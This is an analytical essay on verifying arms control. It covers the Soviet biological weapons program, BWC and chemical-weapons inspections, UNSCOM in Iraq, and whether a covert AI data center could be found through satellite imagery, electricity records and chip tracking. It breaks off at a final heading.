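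The INF Treaty was a sacrifice by that standard. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Soviet military had to give up some of its most advanced systems, especially the Oka, the same missile that turned up in East Germany. Leaving a few with allies made the sacrifice slightly smaller, but by 1990 those allies were abandoning the Soviet bloc and taking the missiles with them.

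### Hidden intentions and hidden actions

Kydd's theory is about hidden intentions, where an observer tries to infer what the other side wants from what it does. The biological program was mainly a problem of hidden action, because outside observers did not know what the Soviets were doing.

In Kydd's game, each player sees the other's first move before making a second move. That was roughly true of missile cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but nobody in the West could see what Biopreparat was doing in Obolensk. The game also gives each state one move per round, whereas the Soviet Union was destroying missiles and developing germ weapons in the same years.

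Walsh also objects to treating a state as one person with one set of beliefs. He wanted to explain why Washington cooperated readily with Gorbachev on security but gave him little economic help. The objection applies at least as well to Moscow. When Gorbachev scrapped the SS-20s, he revealed something about his own priorities but very little about what the 15th Directorate was doing.

### An example with numbers

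A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the discovery should have changed a reasonable person's opinion of Gorbachev. In it, a "sincere" leader really wants to end the arms race, and a "deceiver" uses arms control to gain an advantage.

Start at even odds, a 50 percent chance that the leader is sincere. Then a defector reveals a secret germ program. A deceiver would very probably have one, say 90 percent of the time. A sincere leader might have one too, because he had inherited it, because officials misled him about it or because he was afraid to confess. Say 50 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

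1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 0.56

Odds of 0.56 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 36 percent, so the discovery is bad news but far from proof of deception.

The leader also gave up missiles and troops while foreigners watched. If a sincere leader is six times as likely as a deceiver to do this, the odds that the leader was sincere rise from 0.56 to about 3.3, a probability of about 77 percent. An observer who knew both facts should have trusted the leader more than before learning either.

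The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Chance he is sincere, after the discovery | After the cuts as well |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 36% | 77% |
| Observer starts at 20% instead of 50% | 12% | 45% |
| Observer starts at 80% | 69% | 93% |
| A sincere leader would have such a program only 10% of the time | 10% | 40% |
| The leader also knew and lied, which a sincere one would do 20% of the time | 18% | 57% |
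| The cuts are only twice as likely from a sincere leader | 36% | 53% |

Hawks and doves could look at the same evidence and still disagree because they had different starting points. Someone who had distrusted Moscow for 30 years could reason impeccably and remain doubtful.

The row about lying is closer to the real case than the original assumption, because Gorbachev had already received Zaikov's letter when he misled Thatcher in June 1990. A skeptic could lower the figure further by arguing that the Soviet economy was failing and that any leader, sincere or not, would have had to cut the army to save money. To cancel out the discovery, the cuts must be at least 1.8 times as likely under a sincere leader as under a deceptive one. Letting Eastern Europe go is stronger evidence of sincerity than the troop cuts, since a deceiver who was short of money could have shrunk his army without giving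 up Eastern Europe.

The calculation also treats the program and the cuts as separate pieces of evidence. If Gorbachev had been keeping germs as a substitute for missiles, giving up the missiles would have been a smaller sacrifice and should have impressed observers less. This is the most serious version of the ruse argument, but there is little evidence for it. The Central Committee approved the program's expansion in 1971, 14 years before Gorbachev took office, and researchers have documented no weapon that could have carried its germs to the continental United States.

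With the same figures, a costly signal reveals little about a hidden action. Before any evidence arrives, the chance that the leader has a secret program is 70 percent, halfway between 50 and 90. After he makes the cuts, but before anyone defects, the chance that he is sincere rises to 86 percent, but the chance of a secret program falls only to 56 percent. Even an observer certain of his sincerity would have to put the chance of a secret program at 50 percent, because we assumed that half of all sincere leaders have one.

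Gorbachev's arms offers were therefore probably genuine, although he was willing to deceive other governments while making them. The evidence supports the narrower charge in the Los Angeles Times, of sharp practice and bad faith, much better than the claim that the whole policy was a trick.

### Could he control his military?

Soviet leaders used this explanation themselves. Shevardnadze told parliament in October 1989 that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters" with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Weapons and Warfare calls a similar remark in the same speech dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a document setting out the issues two years earlier, and a 1987 note in Katayev's papers had frankly described the violation.

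Gorbachev also got his way over the radar. He had inherited it half built, and his government stopped construction and dismantled it. In July 1989 his adviser Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for American scientists to board a Soviet cruiser at Yalta and measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead on one of its missiles. The KGB tried to prevent the visit, but Gorbachev overruled it.

The biological program went differently, with missed deadlines and a decree that somebody rewrote before it reached Kalinin. The skeptics were right that the officers who ran it often ignored or misled the political leadership. But Gorbachev's record on the radar suggests that he could have made them end the program if he had cared enough, or if keeping it had hurt him as much as keeping the radar did. The United States publicly refused to conclude new nuclear agreements until the radar was gone. It raised the germ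 program in private, and signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with Gorbachev in July 1991, before the matter was settled.

Bush defended the firm approach in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1991). He wrote that the American demand for strict adherence had produced results in some areas, and that anything less than full compliance with old treaties would affect his judgment of new ones. His report covered the SS-23s and the radar, which was by then the best example of success, but the letter does not mention biological weapons.

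### Are unverified agreements worthless?

The BWC failed at its main purpose in the country with the largest program. It also did some harm because, as Davis complained, people in the West relaxed once they had a treaty. But the United States gave up very little by joining. Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, so the country would probably have gone without biological weapons whether or not Moscow signed. A rival's unverified promise is much more dangerous to a state that gives up something it needs in exchange.

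The treaty was useful once evidence arrived, because without it the Soviet program would have been legal, and Braithwaite and Matlock would have had no violation to protest in May 1990. It also forced the Soviet Union to hide the weapons, which made them useless as a deterrent. These benefits are modest compared with 15 years of undetected violation.

Inspections did not solve every problem either. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in March 1990 Soviet officials refused to let Americans X-ray three missile containers at the Votkinsk plant, which the United States was monitoring under the INF Treaty, and that Baker complained to Shevardnadze. The treaty's inspections had also not uncovered the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, because its rules did not cover allied armies. The United States announced in 2018 that it would withdraw, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed in August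 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By then the treaty had eliminated every SS-20 and kept both countries' missiles of that class out of Europe for most of three decades.

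## How the case changed demands for verification

Both supporters and opponents of inspections under the BWC cite Biopreparat, supporters as proof that a treaty without inspectors fails and opponents as proof that inspectors cannot police biology. Both arguments predated Pasechnik's defection. The British had doubted in 1969 that inspections could work, and in 1984 the United States had called for very intrusive ones in a chemical weapons treaty. The discovery gave both sides a better example, but it changed governments' demands less than the scale of the discovery would suggest. Its best-documented effect was to make American companies more opposed to inspection.

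### Anywhere, at any time

On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of a chemical weapons ban in Geneva. It combined routine checks of facilities that their owners had declared with short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Under the draft, governments could not refuse the short-notice inspections, which newspapers described as "anywhere, at any time".

Negotiators came to call it a challenge inspection when one member names a place it suspects and inspectors go there, whether or not the host has declared it. These inspections were meant to fix a weakness in routine inspection, which is that a government that wants to cheat will probably do so somewhere it has not reported.

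The first version of the American demand for inspections applied to sites that a government owned or controlled. Soviet diplomats objected that this would expose nearly all of Soviet industry while exempting much of private American industry, and Washington later changed the provision. Some diplomats suspected that Reagan administration officials had made the demand because they expected Moscow to reject it. But in August 1987, Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

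The American demand came five and a half years before Pasechnik's defection, so Biopreparat could not have prompted it. If anything, the demand influenced the Soviet program, because the prospect of chemical weapons inspectors led to the Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy Soviet germ stocks.

Once Moscow had agreed, American officials had to consider foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and chemical companies worried about their trade secrets. In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker procedure that gave the host more time and more control over what inspectors saw. If the obstructed visits to Soviet institutes six months earlier had shaped the chemical talks, London and Washington would probably have asked for faster and fuller access. But they were keeping the visits secret, so many of their own chemical negotiators may not have known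 about them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, still lets a member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but the procedure is slower than the one Bush proposed. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority. After the inspectors reach the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and they can then stay for up to 84 hours. Under rules known as managed access, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way. Russian hosts had prepared for the later trilateral visits in much less time.

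In 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on national security grounds. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although governments accused one another of violations during that time. One plausible reason is that an inspection might be inconclusive, and a guilty government that had removed the evidence in time could then claim that the inspectors had cleared it.

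### The experts and the protocol

At their third review conference, in September 1991, the BWC's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific publications and studying satellite images to inspecting sites. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could strengthen confidence in compliance. In September 1994 a special conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and its talks began in January 1995.

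Biopreparat probably had little to do with the 1991 decision, since most delegates knew nothing of the January visits. They did know that the INF Treaty had brought inspectors into the Soviet Union, that the chemical weapons talks were close to agreement, and that UN inspectors had started work in Iraq. By 1994 Yeltsin had publicly admitted the Soviet violation, which made it hard to argue that the BWC was working well enough without checks. His admission may have helped start the protocol talks.

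The United States and Britain, the two governments that knew most about the program, drew different conclusions from it. American delegates argued in 1991 that nobody could effectively verify the BWC, and the United States accepted the expert study as a compromise. Britain became one of the protocol's main supporters. Both had seen the same evidence, so their disagreement suggests that the case did not by itself settle whether governments should demand verification.

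By the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a compromise text of more than 200 pages. Under its main provisions, members would declare certain facilities, including biological defense programs, highest-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organization would send teams to declared sites chosen at random, but the host country would decide how much they could see. A member could also ask for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a suspected site.

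Rules like these would have covered Koltsovo and Obolensk, and Soviet officials would have had to explain large institutes to foreigners every few years. But the rules would have required descriptions of facilities, and the Soviet Union already had one ready for each. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad worked with harmless strains and might not have had to declare anything.

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to catch violators and would put American biological defense work and companies' confidential information at risk. That December, on the last day of the fifth review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year. *The INTENT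 Framework*, a 2025 paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding published by NTI, says that formal work on verification then largely stagnated for two decades, although diplomats still refer to the draft.

The trilateral visits suggest that both American objections can be true, and that a visit too weak to expose a weapons program can still expose a trade secret. The Russian hosts had prepared for their visitors, but the American companies had not. A host hiding a weapons program can reveal less than an honest company that sees no need to prepare.

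Those return visits, especially the two to Pfizer sites, angered the drug industry and are the clearest way Biopreparat influenced the outcome. Exposing the largest known violation of the BWC thus helped weaken support for inspecting compliance with the treaty. There were other influences too. The American government had doubted verification before the Pfizer visits, and the administration that took office in January 2001 was skeptical of several arms control treaties.

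### What repeated visits could add

Supporters of a protocol could say that one round of visits, in January 1991, had achieved more than years of watching from outside. Opponents could reply that the visitors still left without conclusive proof, even with Pasechnik's descriptions to guide them. Inspectors choosing sites from a list would have known far less.

A calculation with invented figures shows what the two sides are really disagreeing about. Suppose a visit to a guilty site turns up a serious contradiction 30 percent of the time. A visit to an innocent site does so 5 percent of the time, because of a real quarantine rule, a nervous technician or a trade secret. Inspectors visit ten sites in each country. If each visit is independent of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction is:

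Guilty country: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent

Innocent country: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

Repeated visits would therefore almost always cast suspicion on a guilty country, but they would also cast suspicion on 40 out of 100 innocent ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the suspicions are followed up. Evans Medical in Liverpool cleared itself by showing the Russians what they asked to see, so a supporter of visits could expect follow-up visits to remove most of the false alarms.

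An opponent would attack the assumption of independence, since the KGB could have coached all ten Soviet institutes in the same way. If the coaching either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, ten visits would reveal no more than one, and the 97 percent would fall to 30. The 1991 visits fit neither extreme, because the staff gave themselves away at Koltsovo but kept to a more consistent story elsewhere. More visits to civilian sites would not have helped at the army's institutes, which Moscow kept closed.

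### The inspectors who found Iraq's program

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify it. About 500 scientists, engineers and technicians had worked on the biological program, according to Smithson, who interviewed dozens of UNSCOM inspectors. Just before the war, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

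Western intelligence knew that Iraq had a biological weapons program but was wrong about much of it. Analysts chose targets partly by outward signs such as guard towers, multiple fences and heavy ventilation. Coalition aircraft hit one research center, Salman Pak, but also destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program. They missed Al Hakam, a dedicated production plant in the desert south of Baghdad, because nobody had identified it. They bombed 19 storage bunkers but none of the places where Iraq had hidden its filled weapons.

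Before the inspectors arrived, the Iraqis secretly destroyed the weapons and the stocks of agent. They kept the Al Hakam plant, with the cover story that it made biological pesticide and protein for animal feed. Scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed how far the weapons work had gone. This closely resembled Soviet mobilization capacity, since the Iraqis gave up their stocks but kept a plant that could replace them.

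Some inspectors realized on their first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying, but proving it took four years. The best clue was Iraq's purchase in 1988 of about 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria. A British company had sold it, and the paperwork named the Ministry of Health as the customer. UNSCOM worked out that Iraq's hospitals could use only a tiny fraction of the imports, and the Iraqis could not account for about 17 tons. Inspectors could ask officials about these figures, return to the same buildings and question the same people again.

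On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the program, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling weapons with the agents and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

Smithson concludes that UNSCOM disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work, and she says outsiders confirmed the Iraqi program through inspections. That gives Kamal too little credit, because Iraq admitted having the weapons only after he defected. But inspectors had already got Iraq to admit producing biological agents, without help from a defector of his rank. In the Soviet case, by contrast, visitors went in only after an insider had told them where to look.

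The inspectors also corrected the intelligence agencies. The United States supplied UNSCOM with satellite pictures and U-2 spy plane flights, and American photo interpreters at first objected when what inspectors found on the ground differed from their reading of the images. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, had the two groups look at the images together, and the interpretations improved.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological weapons program was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Their claim that Iraq had mobile production units relied on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. UN inspectors returned that November but had less than four months before the American-led invasion. Afterward the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the United States and its allies, found no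 active program and no credible evidence of the mobile units.

Pasechnik and Curveball each described a hidden program, but only Pasechnik was right. British officials could test his account at four institutes, whereas in 2002 inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years. Iraq also shows a limit of inspection, because it had destroyed its weapons secretly and could not prove afterward that it had destroyed them all, so even an accurate denial did not persuade Washington.

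### Why the same methods would not have worked in Russia

| Condition | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Invitation, then a voluntary agreement | Ceasefire terms imposed by the Security Council, with economic sanctions |
| Sites open to inspectors | Seven civilian institutes and plants | In law, any site; in practice, Iraq often obstructed |
| Staff on the program | About 65,000 | About 500 |
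| Equipment and supplies | Mostly domestic | Largely imported |
| Time | A few short visits between 1991 and 1994 | More than seven years |
| Senior insider | Before the first visit | After Iraq had admitted production |

Import records were useful in Iraq because the country had to buy much of what it needed. The Soviet Union made most of its own equipment and supplies, although Smithson notes that the Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment abroad. Export controls have the same limitation. Since the mid-1980s the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, has agreed on lists of biological equipment and materials to control. These controls make a program harder for a country that depends on foreign suppliers, but they do much less to hinder an industrial power.

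The two programs came into contact. In mid-1995, while UNSCOM was pressing Baghdad about Al Hakam, Iraqi officials negotiated with a former deputy director of Biopreparat to buy two large fermentation lines, supposedly for making animal feed. Smithson says the former deputy director knew nothing about making animal feed. The Iraqis traveled to Russia to look at fermenters that Soviet engineers had designed for growing plague bacteria, but Russia did not grant an export license.

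Size probably did not protect the Soviet program from inspectors. A program with 65,000 workers has more buildings to explain and more people who might contradict their managers, and visits to four institutes in 1991 were enough to make the inspectors certain that their hosts were lying. Unlike the trilateral teams, UNSCOM had the power to choose sites, return to them and punish refusal. The Security Council could impose those terms on Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, but not on a nuclear power with a veto. Biology made both inspections difficult, but the difference in results came mainly from politics. Smithson faults London and Washington for not using enough political or economic pressure after the visits to force the Soviet program to close. They had some leverage because Moscow wanted Western aid, but far less than they had over Iraq.

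### An AI system that everyone can trust

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He introduced the idea by blaming the Covid-19 pandemic on reckless experiments abroad, so the Soviet program does not seem to have been his reason. The proposal was still a notable change for a government that had rejected the protocol partly because it thought traditional means could not verify the BWC.

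Little has followed from the promise. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) listed it among the developments that preceded the members' talks that December. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that AI verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion in the BWC.

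In theory, an AI system could search scientific publications, satellite images, genetic databases and governments' declarations for patterns that deserve a closer look. Smith and colleagues point out that much of this data is incomplete and easy to misread. Peaceful and forbidden work can look identical, so the software might flag an unusual laboratory without revealing its purpose. The BWC has no organization that could examine the result, hear the accused government's reply and decide what to do.

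American analysts tried something similar by hand in the 1980s. According to Smithson, their reviews of Soviet scientific literature helped produce a correct consensus that Moscow was trying to genetically engineer disease agents. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. Software could read far more papers, but a suspicious government could still dismiss its inferences. An American system would also have to persuade Russia and China that it was not built to accuse them. Smithson supports better AI analysis but argues that even a successful system would not remove the need for inspections, which can collect concrete evidence and dismantle what they find.

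### Smaller proposals

SIPRI researchers see more immediate use for AI in paperwork. BWC members are supposed to exchange declarations each year about their laboratories, vaccine plants and defense programs, but this is voluntary and many do not take part. Of 189 members, 60 submitted a declaration every year from 2020 and 53 submitted none in that period, including 35 that have never submitted one since the practice began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to staff shortages and poor coordination between ministries rather than to political resistance.

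They suggest that governments use AI to extract information from old forms and flag inconsistencies between a new declaration and the last one, which an official would check before the new one is sent. They also propose a shared digital ledger that would record a time-stamped fingerprint of each document, so that any later change could be detected. No government has yet used either tool for its BWC declarations.

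These tools could help honest governments that lack staff. They would not have caught the Soviet Union, whose declarations were false but could easily have been consistent from year to year, and secure time stamps would not have exposed the false content. The main benefit for detection would be indirect, because complete reports from honest countries would leave inspectors or analysts with fewer innocent gaps to investigate.

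Bijl and colleagues propose rating individual laboratories on four indicators instead of asking whether a government has broken the treaty. Technical risk covers dangerous agents that a laboratory has no good reason to hold or cannot contain safely. Executive oversight covers leadership and safety committees, negligence covers records and staff vetting, and transparency covers openness to audits and outside review. Assessors score each indicator from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and can average the scores. An average in the worst tier could justify a formal investigation.

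The framework has a diplomatic advantage because placing a laboratory in the third tier does not accuse its government of making weapons. Assessors would not have to prove intent, and the framework would also catch dangerous carelessness. The paper acknowledges that governments might object to the audits as espionage, that poorer countries could struggle to meet the standards, and that the BWC has no trained auditors to apply them.

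Averaging is a more serious problem for cases like Biopreparat. An institute that scored 4 for transparency and 4 for technical risk, but 1 each for strong management and an excellent safety record, would average 2.5. That is midway between the tier for probably peaceful laboratories with inconsistent safety and the tier for clear violations. Many Soviet institutes had strict security, expert managers and advanced containment. Iraq's plants lacked physical containment and would have scored worse, so the framework might have rated Iraq's smaller, cruder program as the greater concern. Using the worst score instead of the average, or treating refusal of an audit as enough to start an investigation, would reduce this problem, but neither would help with an undeclared site.

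### The talks in 2026

In 2022, the BWC's members began a new attempt to strengthen the treaty by setting up a working group at the ninth review conference. The group covers scientific cooperation, developments in science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, assistance to countries under attack, and the BWC's organization and finances. It can propose legally binding measures, which had hardly been on the agenda since 2001.

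Progress has been slow. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for the following February. When the August session began, the group had spent 50 working days on the substance and had ten left (CBW Events, 2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress that month on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. They remained divided over controls on transfers of biological technology, with some governments wanting easier access and others wanting to keep their right to restrict it.

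The August session ended on the 21st with a brief procedural report, and delegates received a seventh revision of the draft final report six days later (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*, 2026), and will meet in Geneva under the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. The members' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The tenth review conference is due in 2027, but its dates were still undecided in August.

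The BWC Working Group must adopt its report by consensus, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Russia, which the United States accuses of keeping an offensive program, can therefore block any proposal for inspections, and so can the United States, which blocked the last one. If the group agrees in December, its recommendations will go to the review conference, but governments would still have to negotiate any inspection system and decide whether to join it.

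## Could a hidden AI data center be found?

An agreement to limit AI could rely on counting computer chips. The BWC has no equivalent, because a laboratory can grow a great deal of bacteria from a small sample. Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few manufacturers and together use as much electricity as a city. A covert AI project, meaning one that a state or company hides because it breaks a rule they have publicly accepted, should therefore be harder to conceal than Pasechnik's institute in the middle of Leningrad. Researchers who have studied the problem mostly agree that this is true of very large sites. They are much less confident about small ones, and each year a smaller site can do the same work.

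### What a large site gives away

Researchers usually count computing power, or compute, in units of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Each chip draws 700 watts, and servers, network switches and cooling need power too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. At the paper's rate of about 5,500 American homes per 6 megawatts, that is as much electricity as roughly 120,000 homes use.

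Utilities have to deliver a large data center's power through substations and high-voltage lines, which appear even in publicly available satellite pictures. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site also needs chillers or cooling towers. The cost is also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, describes governments and AI developers investing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars in such sites.

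Investigators could trace AI chips before they reach a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most countries that wanted a large stock of AI chips today would have to import them, as Iraq imported its growth medium, and this would leave similar records. China is a partial exception, because Huawei makes AI chips there.

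An agreement could also make concealment itself a violation. Declarations under the BWC are voluntary, so leaving out a laboratory has never proved that a country broke the treaty. If a treaty required members to declare every data center above some size, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it was used for.

### A limit to check against

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of this kind by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. No government has adopted it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1,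 a Chinese model, took about four times as many. Owners would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

The table shows how quickly clusters, or groups of connected chips, could reach that ceiling. The times are from Scher and colleagues, and most of the physical descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach the ceiling | What an observer could see from outside |
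|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Under 3 hours | Substations, transmission lines, heat |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 1.2 days | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 117 days | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container |

These times assume that the chips run continuously at their full rated speed, which real chips don't. Even at a fifth of that speed, 1,000 chips would pass the ceiling in about two months, so anyone enforcing this treaty would have to find clusters that look like the back of a hotel from the outside.

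### Counting chips or looking for buildings

Some early proposals relied heavily on finding the buildings. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues considered infrared imaging especially promising because chips give off so much heat. They noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already uses satellite pictures to check what governments report and to plan inspections. They also suggested monitoring electricity use and searching customs data for chip shipments far larger than a region's declared sites could need.

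Scher and Thiergart doubted that a search for buildings would catch a determined state. They expected developers to learn to train one model across many separate data centers, so that 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might replace one with 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and they counted about 500 data centers worldwide that already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. They thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they did not want a treaty to depend on it.

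A search for buildings would also send inspectors to many of the wrong ones. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used at the time powered work other than AI, and some data centers run governments' classified networks. A government might refuse to open such a building for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed following the chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them to the data centers where they end up. Inspectors could count the chips at both ends, and future chips could carry hardware that confirms their location.

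The small number of factories is the best argument for this approach, but it applies only to future chips. Millions are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Under their proposed treaty, authorities would register every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take about two years.

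Scher and colleagues also rated how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors checking on another country.

| Method | Smallest cluster for which they rate it very useful | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | 10,000 H100s | Nothing from the host in the case of satellites; aircraft need access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | 10,000 | The utility's cooperation |
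| Inspections | 100 | A site to suspect and permission to enter it |
| Sales and supply records | 16 | Complete and honest records |
| Monitoring the black market | 16 | Intelligence on smugglers |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and nobody has tested them on a real hidden cluster. The methods that work for small clusters mostly depend on records kept by others, and a government could order its own companies to falsify theirs. Scher and colleagues reply that even a secret state program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is reasonable for Nvidia chips, because an inspector could compare the buyer's records with the seller's, but it is less reassuring for chips that a country makes itself.

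### What open sources have located

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has no legal powers or secret intelligence, but it has been looking for the largest data centers. Its staff look for leads in news reports, permits and company documents, then check them against satellite images. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts, with chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s.

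In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory used Epoch's data to see how many chips outsiders could account for. Epoch had traced 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them, but it had located the buildings that held 15 percent, or about 3 million.

Epoch looked only for large and fairly visible sites, so its 15 percent does not mean that owners are hiding the other 85 percent. An intelligence agency could presumably find more. But the sites Epoch did find belonged mostly to companies that had made little effort to conceal them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many smaller ones, under 100 megawatts, could together hold a significant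 amount of compute.

That leaves 4.5 million chips that Epoch has not traced to a particular company. About 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

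This limit is shaky because more than 12 million chips have a known owner but are not in any building that Epoch has located, and a government could use some of them for a covert project. But a single cluster of a million H100s would need about 1,300 megawatts, and satellites would probably find it before a chip count was finished. The unlocated chips are more worrying if their owners have divided them among many small sites.

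### Ten megawatts, and how many buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to identify data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

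Cooling equipment explains the difference. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square meters, but it needs the cooling usually found in much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket, and 100 H100s need only the packaged air-conditioning units found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

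Suppose that inspectors decided to visit every data center in the world above 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, puts the number between 335 and 1,325, with 70 percent confidence. If the inspectors could clear ten sites a week, a pace invented for this example, the work would take:

335 ÷ 10 = about 34 weeks

1,325 ÷ 10 = about 133 weeks, or two and a half years

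Now suppose that they lowered the threshold to 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers:

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 weeks, or 19 years

30,000 ÷ 10 = 3,000 weeks, or 58 years

With ten times as many inspectors, the second search would still take two to six years, but 100 chips running at full speed would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in 117 days. In practice, inspectors would save time by starting with sales records and declarations instead of visiting every building.

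The counts are also too low. Pilz and Heim thought they had missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves, and more data centers have been built since 2023. Their figures also cover only buildings known to be data centers, whereas a disguised one could look like any other business with a steady demand for power. At 10 megawatts, those businesses include aluminum smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A treaty organization could check a list of that length, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter. At 0.1 megawatts, the United States has millions of comparable customers, so power use reveals almost nothing.

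### Why smaller sites matter more each year

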